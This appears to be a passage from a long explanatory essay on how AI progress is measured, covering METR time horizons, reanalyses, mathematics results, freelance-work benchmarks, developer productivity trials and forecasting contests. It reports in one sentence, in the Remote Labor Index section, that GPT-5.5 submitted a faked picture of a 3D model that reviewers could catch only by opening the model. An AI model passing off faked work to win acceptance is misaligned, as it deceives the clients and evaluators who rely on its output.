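| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
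| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

Time-horizon estimates have become much less certain as they have grown. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6 it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that the lengths of those tasks are more often guesses, and that the best models now solve nearly all of the suite's tasks. The point where the curve crosses 50% success therefore depends on a handful of failures.

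The wide interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate makes short-term growth rates very unreliable. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, six months later, the horizon grew 5.2-fold, a doubling every two and a half months. The doubling time would be five months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of its interval, and about five weeks if it is at the top.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra had guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and by early March thought that forecast was much too low. Because 24 hours is above METR's 16-hour limit, the chart could not reliably check the forecast.

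The choice of method also affects the estimates. METR (2026) tried several changes to its own analysis in March, and ErnestScribbler (2026) tried others in late November in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the 15% of tasks that are public | Opus 4.6 drops by 40%, to about 7 hours; other models barely change | METR |
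| Correct for errors in the human times | Leading models drop by about 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible | METR |
| Cap task length at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | METR |
| Take account of people's failed attempts | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the differences between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | ErnestScribbler |

METR's three changes lower the horizons, while allowing for failed human attempts raises them, so the direction of the overall error is unclear. But the growth rate hardly changes. ErnestScribbler's doubling times stayed within 10% of METR's in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A 2.3-fold error is then equivalent to misdating the trend by about eight months at the old pace, or by four to five months at the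 recent one.

If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most capable people, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy tasks, and the estimates of the latest horizons and the growth rate would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

### From 50% to 80% and 99%

A 50% horizon describes a model that fails half the time, and a business that wants unsupervised work will ask for a much higher reliability threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple conversion in 2025. Suppose that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon, h, so the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). Setting this equal to a success rate q and solving for t gives

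horizon at q = h × ln q / ln 0.5

For a model with a 10-hour horizon, the factor is 0.32 at 80% success and 0.0145 at 99%. METR's logistic curve gives different values, and the last column below applies the slope of GPT-5's curve to the same model.

| Success rate required | Constant rate of failure | Logistic curve with GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
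| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 95% | 44 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |

An enthusiast could say this model does ten-hour jobs, while a sceptic could say it can be trusted for only nine minutes, or even two minutes.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter than Ord's formula predicts. The formula gives 30 minutes for o3 and 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR measured 20 and 25 minutes. The gap has since widened. In early 2026 the best public models had 50% horizons of up to about 12 hours, for which the formula gives an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but their measured 80% horizons were a little over one hour.

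Errors in the recorded human times explain part of the difference. Wrong task lengths blur the relation between length and success, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon. In the same March analysis, METR estimated that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and could not rule out 50% longer. The larger correction would bring o3 up to the formula's 30 minutes but would leave GPT-5 at about 37 minutes, below the formula's 44.

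The rest probably comes from the tasks themselves. Ord's formula assumes that tasks of equal length are equally hard for a model, which they are not. METR reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on all six attempts, failed another third on all six, and had mixed results on the rest. Its best-of-6 score on these tasks was therefore about 67%, and its all-of-6 score about 33%. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only 3% of tasks.

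METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would ruin the estimate. If faulty marking made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, since the trends for those two have been very similar.

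That expectation is now in some doubt. In the ten months from o3 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled about every three and a half months, while the best 80% horizon doubled about every six months. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed the same difference, and one suggested that progress at 80% had returned to its earlier, slower pace after o3. The longest 50% horizons are the least reliable of these numbers, so the difference may shrink once METR has better tasks. Until then, the evidence that progress accelerated in 2025 is stronger at 50% than at 80%.

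### A second look at METR's data

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for all 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation between length and difficulty from the data, using one flexible curve for all the models.

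The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, which supports METR's assumption, but it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. There, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes a few minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart.

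To test their curve, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four and predicted the results in the fifth. Their predictions beat those of a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 scoring measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. The two methods gave almost the same horizons for the strongest models, so the reanalysis changes the estimates for 2023 and 2024 more than the recent ones that people argue about.

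They did not dispute the exponential growth. METR does not use release dates to calculate time horizons, so the straight line on its logarithmic chart reflects the data rather than the formula.

They also found that attempts at the same task agree far more often than METR's method assumes. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. The GPT-5 example showed the same pattern. Repeated attempts therefore provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

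Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives each model an ability score, which is not in minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's horizons may therefore rank models' ability at software tasks very well while slightly misstating how long those tasks are. This could matter more as METR adds longer tasks, because the suite they studied stops at about 30 hours and difficulty may not keep rising evenly with length beyond that. A second flat stretch in difficulty, between one day and one week for example, would make horizons jump without much change in the models.

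### Hours or points on the vertical axis

Epoch AI used the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to build a capability index that it updates with new models. The index has risen in nearly a straight line, with a somewhat steeper slope since 2024. METR's time horizons, plotted in hours, stay near zero for years and then rise steeply. People have used the index to depict AI progress as steady and the horizons to depict it as explosive.

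Gregory Lewis, one of the critics whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in August 2026 that Epoch's steady rise and METR's exponential growth show the same trend. In Epoch's formula, a model's chance of success depends on its ability minus the difficulty of the benchmark. In METR's, it depends on the logarithm of the model's horizon minus the logarithm of the task's length. The logarithm of the horizon corresponds to ability in Epoch's formula, so a steady rise in ability becomes exponential growth when converted to hours.

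The raw scores work the same way. If a suite's tasks were spread evenly over 16 doublings of length, from two seconds to about 36 hours, a model would gain one sixteenth of the tasks, or about six percentage points, each time its horizon doubled. Lewis found this rate in METR's data. A steady gain of six points every few months is therefore linear growth in score and exponential growth in time horizon.

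The choice of axis decides how large each step looks:

| Step | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 133 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 582 | 2.4 |

The later step is more than four times as large as the earlier one in minutes, but less than half as large in doublings.

Lewis thinks that reading ability directly in hours leads to absurd conclusions. On METR's newer suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719. Taken literally, that single update added more ability than the whole previous history of AI. He suggests that the exponential growth partly reflects how long people take, because the time someone needs for a problem rises steeply as it moves beyond their ability. A mathematics student may need weeks for a question that a professor answers in minutes, but few would call the professor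 a thousand times better at mathematics. A task's length also depends on who does it, since METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks from METR's code.

He does not claim that Epoch's index is the true scale. Its equal steps depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, and another curve that fits the scores nearly as well would space the models differently. He also suspects that the tests partly explain why both measures show faster progress since 2024. Reasoning benchmarks multiplied just as reasoning models appeared, and at about the same point METR's suite changes from very short tasks to longer ones that separate models more sharply. He calls that evidence far from conclusive.

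The case for measuring progress in hours is that an hour means something outside the test. A two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon, whereas an index of 150 is not one and a half times an index of 100. METR also argues, in its note on measures of ability, that if a model had the same horizon on every kind of task, anyone could predict its success on a new task from the time a person needs. Employers pay by the hour, so a model that can take on twice as much work before someone has to step in may be worth about twice as much. Nguyen and Fithian agree that human time is a strong predictor of success on METR's software tasks.

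The prediction is much weaker outside software. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve reading a screen, and about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 making coffee in a real kitchen. OpenAI found no relation between its models' success at freelance programming jobs and the jobs' prices, which are a fair proxy for hours.

Lewis seems right that the curve on a chart of hours cannot establish that ability is exploding, because a logarithmic scale straightens it. But a model that could reliably do week-long projects would still change what a company can delegate, whether or not anyone calls it "forty times more capable" than one limited to an hour. The two sides are arguing about "capability", and neither has a unit for it. The dispute would mostly subside if people stated their claims as predictions about particular tasks.

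### Whether rivals are catching up

The choice of scale also determines whether weaker models are catching up with stronger ones. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a company that spends exponentially more on training with one on a fixed budget, whose models improve only because hardware and methods get better for everyone. They prove that the gap between the two eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, because both approach that limit, but can persist or grow on a measure without one.

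One example compares two software engineers who use AI. The first checks the model's code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each stretch, so the benefit stops growing at a 100% success rate. The second wants to hand over the longest possible job at an acceptable error rate, and the length of that job has no maximum. Over time, the first engineer will care less about which model to buy, while the second will keep paying for the best.

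Ord's formula quantifies this. For example, two hypothetical models might both start with a one-hour horizon, with the leader's doubling every four months and the follower's every eight.

| After | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's | Gap in success rate | Gap in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 92% | 78% | 13 points | 5 hours |
| 2 years | 99% | 92% | 7 points | 56 hours |
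| 3 years | 99.9% | 97% | 3 points | 489 hours |

Someone who quotes success rates would report that the follower has almost caught up, while someone who quotes time horizons would say it is falling further behind. The gap also grows when measured in nines, the number of tenfold drops in the error rate, from 0.4 after one year to 1.3 after three.

Fogelson and colleagues find that, under mild conditions, the gap between leader and follower on a measure without a limit vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing. If the leader's computing grows as b^t and the follower's as a^t, the gap between the logarithms of their computing grows without end, while the gap between the logarithms of those logarithms settles at a constant.

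They apply the same reasoning to safety tests. If a model's rate of harmful behaviour halves every year while the damage from each case triples, the test score keeps improving but the expected harm grows by half every year. They advise policymakers to decide which quantity matters before asking whether it is converging. Small open models have often matched expensive ones within a year, which encourages the view that regulators will have to deal with many actors. That view holds for abilities where a certain level of performance is enough, but may fail where a lead in task length or reliability matters.

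### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Two well-known accounts of where AI is heading appeared in April 2025, a few weeks after METR's paper. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates rapidly. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and predicts that its effects will take decades.

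*AI 2027* relied heavily on METR's curve. Its team called the curve the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. They expected growth faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, for example, infinitely many doublings would fit into 60 months, so the curve would pass any finite length by then.

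In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's thread pointed out that the scenario's fastest line put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. The commenter called this strong evidence against the forecast. The leading 80% horizon was still only a little over an hour in early 2026. But a reader who mistakenly compared the four-hour forecast with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, which was 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, would have found it almost exactly right.

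Narayanan and Kapoor can accept every point on METR's chart and still doubt that such measurements determine how fast AI changes the economy. Companies have to reorganise work around a new tool, and real jobs are messier than test tasks. METR supplies some of the evidence for this. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the models it tests do worse on messier ones. Their performance also drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR's trials of how much AI speeds up experienced programmers have also given less dramatic results than its time-horizon measurements.

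METR's update of 20 November 2026 partly tested this objection. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities kept growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI tests for METR, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the failures.

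As with the Apple puzzles, a score of zero doesn't mean the model would never succeed. If METR's staff had marked 20 designs and found none useful, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 14%. Even that would be far too low for a model that chooses research directions unsupervised.

### Anthropic's internal index

The argument about the shape of the curve now draws on AI companies' internal data, which include scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data, including its own version of Epoch's index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main result as abilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably mainly because of AI's own contribution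 to research. Mowshowitz noted that this was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, although the scenario's 80% horizon had been far ahead of the real one.

The result depends on which models are in the series. Mowshowitz wrote that with public models only, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That is reasonable evidence, but internal models enter the series earlier than they would if the company waited to release them, so if only the latest part of a series includes them, that part will look steeper.

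"Twice as fast" also compares intervals on the index, and Lewis doubts that those intervals are meaningful. An index with a different S-curve or mixture of benchmarks could show a larger or smaller acceleration from the same models. METR relied on more than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders are left with the weaker part of the case.

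The same acceleration can also appear as several very different multiples. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall figure:

| Quantity | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Overall abilities, on Anthropic's index | About 2 times |
| Improvements in algorithms and methods alone | 2 to 3 times |
| Researchers' labour needed to start such a speed-up | 4 to 9 times |
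| Researchers' labour needed to sustain it until now | Perhaps 10 times |
| Anthropic staff's informal reports of their own speed-up | About 12 times |

Overall abilities also depend on computing, which did not speed up in the same way, so methods have to improve faster than the total. Cotra squares the figure for methods to get the labour figures, assuming that labour and computing for experiments matter equally. Under that assumption, doubling output with fixed computing takes four times the labour. The increase to ten allows for the easy ideas being found first. Cotra says each step is a rough assumption, and a headline could accurately quote either the 2 or the 12.

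If companies do find the easy ideas first, a steady trend on such an index can also hide a speed-up. A company then needs increasing research effort to keep its index rising at the same rate, and AI could supply much of that effort while the trend stayed straight.

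## Solved problems and paid work, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders can see little of the data behind claims about AI research inside the companies. Mathematics and freelance work are easier to judge, because anyone can read a published proof and a client either accepts a job or sends it back. In both fields, people have set AI's record achievements against its failure rate on ordinary tasks.

### Ten Erdős problems with existing solutions

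Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website and marks as open or solved. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University browsing the list one evening in October 2025. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI ran thousands of GPT-5 queries on the open problems and reported solutions to ten. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades.

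Bloom objected that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a paper with the solution. GPT-5 had found such papers, and Weil deleted the announcement. Ten was the correct number of successful literature searches, which are useful when a paper is obscure, but none of the ten results was a new proof.

The site's own totals also mix new solutions with older ones. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

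In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with internal Claude models. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

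Twelve days later, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (2026), compared the proof with a longer record. djbinder ranked mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four. The earlier total was therefore at most 31 in 34 years, or less than one a year, so the recent pace is at least 70 times the old average. A sceptic can correctly reply that 68 of the 100 are still open, but that figure is very weak evidence about the pace.

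Ranking problems by mentions prevents anyone from picking problems because AI solved them, but it measures how much attention a problem gets rather than how hard it is. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a METR note from August 2026, uses a cruder version of the same idea, the rate at which people solve problems on pre-existing lists such as Hilbert's and the Millennium Prize problems. METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated but found it hard to say by how much.

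djbinder also tested the belief that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A conjecture usually claims that something is true in every case, so a single exception refutes it, and a fast computer might find exceptions by searching without much insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. The human figure is essential here, because a fifth could sound like a lot on its own.

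### What a count of solutions omits

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noticed that the company had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. The success rate would be 50% if it had tried 20 problems and 1% if it had tried 1,000.

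For its next release, OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, introduced 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) broke the results down into percentages that give three success rates.

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of the 4,000 tried |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
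| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete proof in Lean | About 156 | 3.9% |

The remaining results mostly solve special cases. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They call the overall rate "insanely impressive" but note that it is far below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The company had previously used swarms of 10,000 agents, but this time it spent much less on each problem.

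Comparing the 9.3% with a human baseline of zero is misleading, because a problem leaves the list of open problems as soon as somebody solves it, so the human score is always zero. Many people have tried and failed to solve some of the problems, while others have drawn little interest. Epoch AI observed that many Erdős problems had attracted little attention and eventually proved easy.

Failed attempts also raise the cost per solution. OpenAI says the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If each failed problem cost the same, OpenAI paid for nearly 11 problems per result, or about $1,100 to $11,000. The cost may be higher, because a model can stop early when it finds a proof but tends to use up its budget when it fails.

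Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that recorded failures as well as successes. Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems that were significant and difficult. Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with bigger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more.

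| Attempts counted | Problems solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each problem | 2 of 68 | About $20,000 | About $10,000 |
| All attempts | 5 of 68 | More than $220,000 | More than $44,000 |
| Successful attempts only | 5 | Not comparable | $47 to $1,384 per attempt |

An announcement that quoted only the last row would make Astra look hundreds of times cheaper than the second row does. The extra attempts also showed that luck mattered on some problems but not on others. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It needed several tries for the other three, and each of those solutions cost more than the $300 limit. It failed all 172 attempts at the remaining problems, which puts its average success rate on them below about 1.7%.

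The test may also understate what the models can prove, because writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because the Lean library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

A count of solutions does not show how much people helped, either. A model sometimes produces the whole argument and sometimes supplies one step of a proof that a mathematician has planned. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That is strong evidence about what an expert and Claude can do together, but it does not show how Claude would have done alone.

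### When one proof is enough

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is valid because it passed the computer's check, however many attempts failed before it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the results up to July 2026 an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

The computer checks only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, so a person still has to check that this statement matches the original conjecture. This can be easy for a famous problem. OpenAI's October release included a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake.

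Predicting the next result requires a success rate. A mathematician deciding whether to spend $300 on a different Erdős problem should look at Astra's 3% success rate, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is little help. Funders and forecasters also need to know whether the rate is rising, which Epoch AI can measure by running new models on the same 68 problems with the same budget. Because the solutions will eventually appear in training data, Epoch AI plans to drop any problem solved before a model's training ended.

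### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration objecting to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, reproduces the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

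The medallists argue that the number of solved problems used to be a fair measure of progress in understanding. A proof of a famous conjecture almost always contained new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. A company that produces proofs quickly can raise the count without this later work, and the medallists fear that a mass of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground". They also complain that rushed announcements leave no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work.

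Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. A community of mathematicians may have to interpret an AI's proof, as already happens with some human proofs.

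Both sides could be right about different proofs, and the evidence so far is mixed. Leech and colleagues quote one verdict of "nothing much" on the originality of the zeta function proof. They also report that the proof makes many other results unconditional, and that four other papers in the same release and at least one outside it already build on it. A count of solved problems does not show whether mathematicians read and absorb the proofs. The medallists' worry would be easier to assess if somebody compared the share of AI proofs that lead to a simplified version, a lecture course or a new method with the share for human proofs of similar problems.

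### The Remote Labor Index

Most paid work involves no famous problem and no automatic check. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had commissioned. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, the 240 projects come from 358 verified freelancers on the website Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. The projects took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours each and were worth about $600 on average.

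The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human reviewers compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best system | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 95.8% |
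| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 83.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 58.7% |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An enthusiast can use the first and last rows of the table to say that the acceptance rate grew more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while a sceptic can use the same rows to say that the best agent still fails most freelance jobs, or that the failure rate fell by only two-fifths.

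Some of the growth came from the test set-up. For the July round, the testers added a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the other models. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still above the 8.3% of the next model, Claude Opus 4.8.

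The percentages matter more to an employer when converted into hours. Suppose a client gives every project to the agent first, spends an hour checking the result, and hires a person for the median 11.5 hours if the work fails. The client saves time only if the agent succeeds on more than 8.7% of projects (1/11.5). At 2.5% the client loses about 43 minutes per project, and at 41.3% the client saves about 3 hours 45 minutes. On these assumptions, trying the agent first began to save time somewhere between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while agents were still failing on more than 80% of projects.

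Judging by money gives a later date. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 limit on every project, it would have spent a quarter of the average project price, and a 16.1% success rate would not have covered that spending. A 41.3% success rate would have covered it if the limit was the same.

For now, people have to check the work. The testers tried AI judges, which ranked the models roughly correctly but overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of one 3D model, which reviewers could detect only by opening the 3D model. A project's length was also a poor guide to its difficulty, so time horizons, which predict success fairly well in software, did not predict it well on these projects.

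Epoch AI found a similar split on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. An early attempt by one researcher had failed on every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each earned 65% of the marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. A score such as 65% includes partial credit, which is useful for measuring improvement, while a pass or fail against the employee standard shows whether a manager could hand over the job.

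### METR's trial with experienced developers

The Remote Labor Index tests agents working alone, while METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps people who use it as a tool. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

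The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers surveyed by METR had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

Sceptics quoted the 19% slowdown and enthusiasts could quote the developers' own estimates, but neither number shows how much AI helps programmers in general. The slowdown had a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 39%, and it applied to 16 developers who knew their code extremely well and used the tools of early 2025. The more lasting finding is that the developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Informal reports of speed-ups are therefore weak evidence, including the report by Anthropic's staff that they work about 12 times faster.

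METR began repeating the experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Developers who returned from it | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
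| Newly recruited developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR did not trust the new figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. For example, if AI saves 10% of the time on seven of a developer's ten equally long tasks and 70% on the other three, the average saving is 28%, but the trial measures only 10% if the developer withholds those three. METR therefore thought the real speed-up was probably larger than its estimates and began to redesign the study.

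*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites both experiments as reasons to doubt that benchmark gains translate directly into productivity. It proposes that companies run such trials themselves and record how researchers spend their time. The second trial supports that advice, since outside experimenters can no longer easily find developers willing to give up the tools.

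### Two forecasting contests

Forecasts are easy to score because the event either happens or does not. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus that is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Metaculus separately compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on questions from May to August. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question.

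These results are compatible because first place in an open contest is a maximum, like Mac Hack's best tournament, while the team comparison is closer to an average. First place gives little information about the other bots, and the ten professionals may not have entered the Cup.

Combining forecasts can also help people more than it helps bots. When ten forecasters make different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel. Bots that rely on similar models and read the same news tend to be wrong together. If each forecaster's error has a variance v and any two errors have a correlation r, the average of ten forecasts has an error variance of

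v × (r + (1 − r)/10)

If people have v = 1 and r = 0.3, while bots have v = 0.58 and r = 0.6, both teams have an error variance of 0.37. The teams would tie even though a typical bot would beat a typical person.

The professionals' lead was about as small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year earlier, so the change over time is larger than either result. Metaculus bases these scores on 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' probabilities for what happened. A lead of 20 points means the professionals gave the true outcome about 22% more probability on average, and a lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more.

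### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and Rishi Bommasani expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. But they describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones.

There is good reason to expect such a gap. When a computer can check the answer, a developer can train a model on millions of graded attempts, and a user can retry and keep only the successes. Lean provides such a check for mathematics. Nobody has an equally reliable check for a research plan or an architect's drawing, and the AI judges failed at grading freelance work. METR also found in November that none of the models' designs for new AI tests was useful, which fits this explanation.

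The Remote Labor Index fits it less well. Human reviewers judge its projects, with no automatic check, yet the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could answer that a freelance brief is much more precise than most of what a company needs from its staff. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the length of the job mattered more than whether the results could be checked automatically. On a set of AI research tasks, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours.

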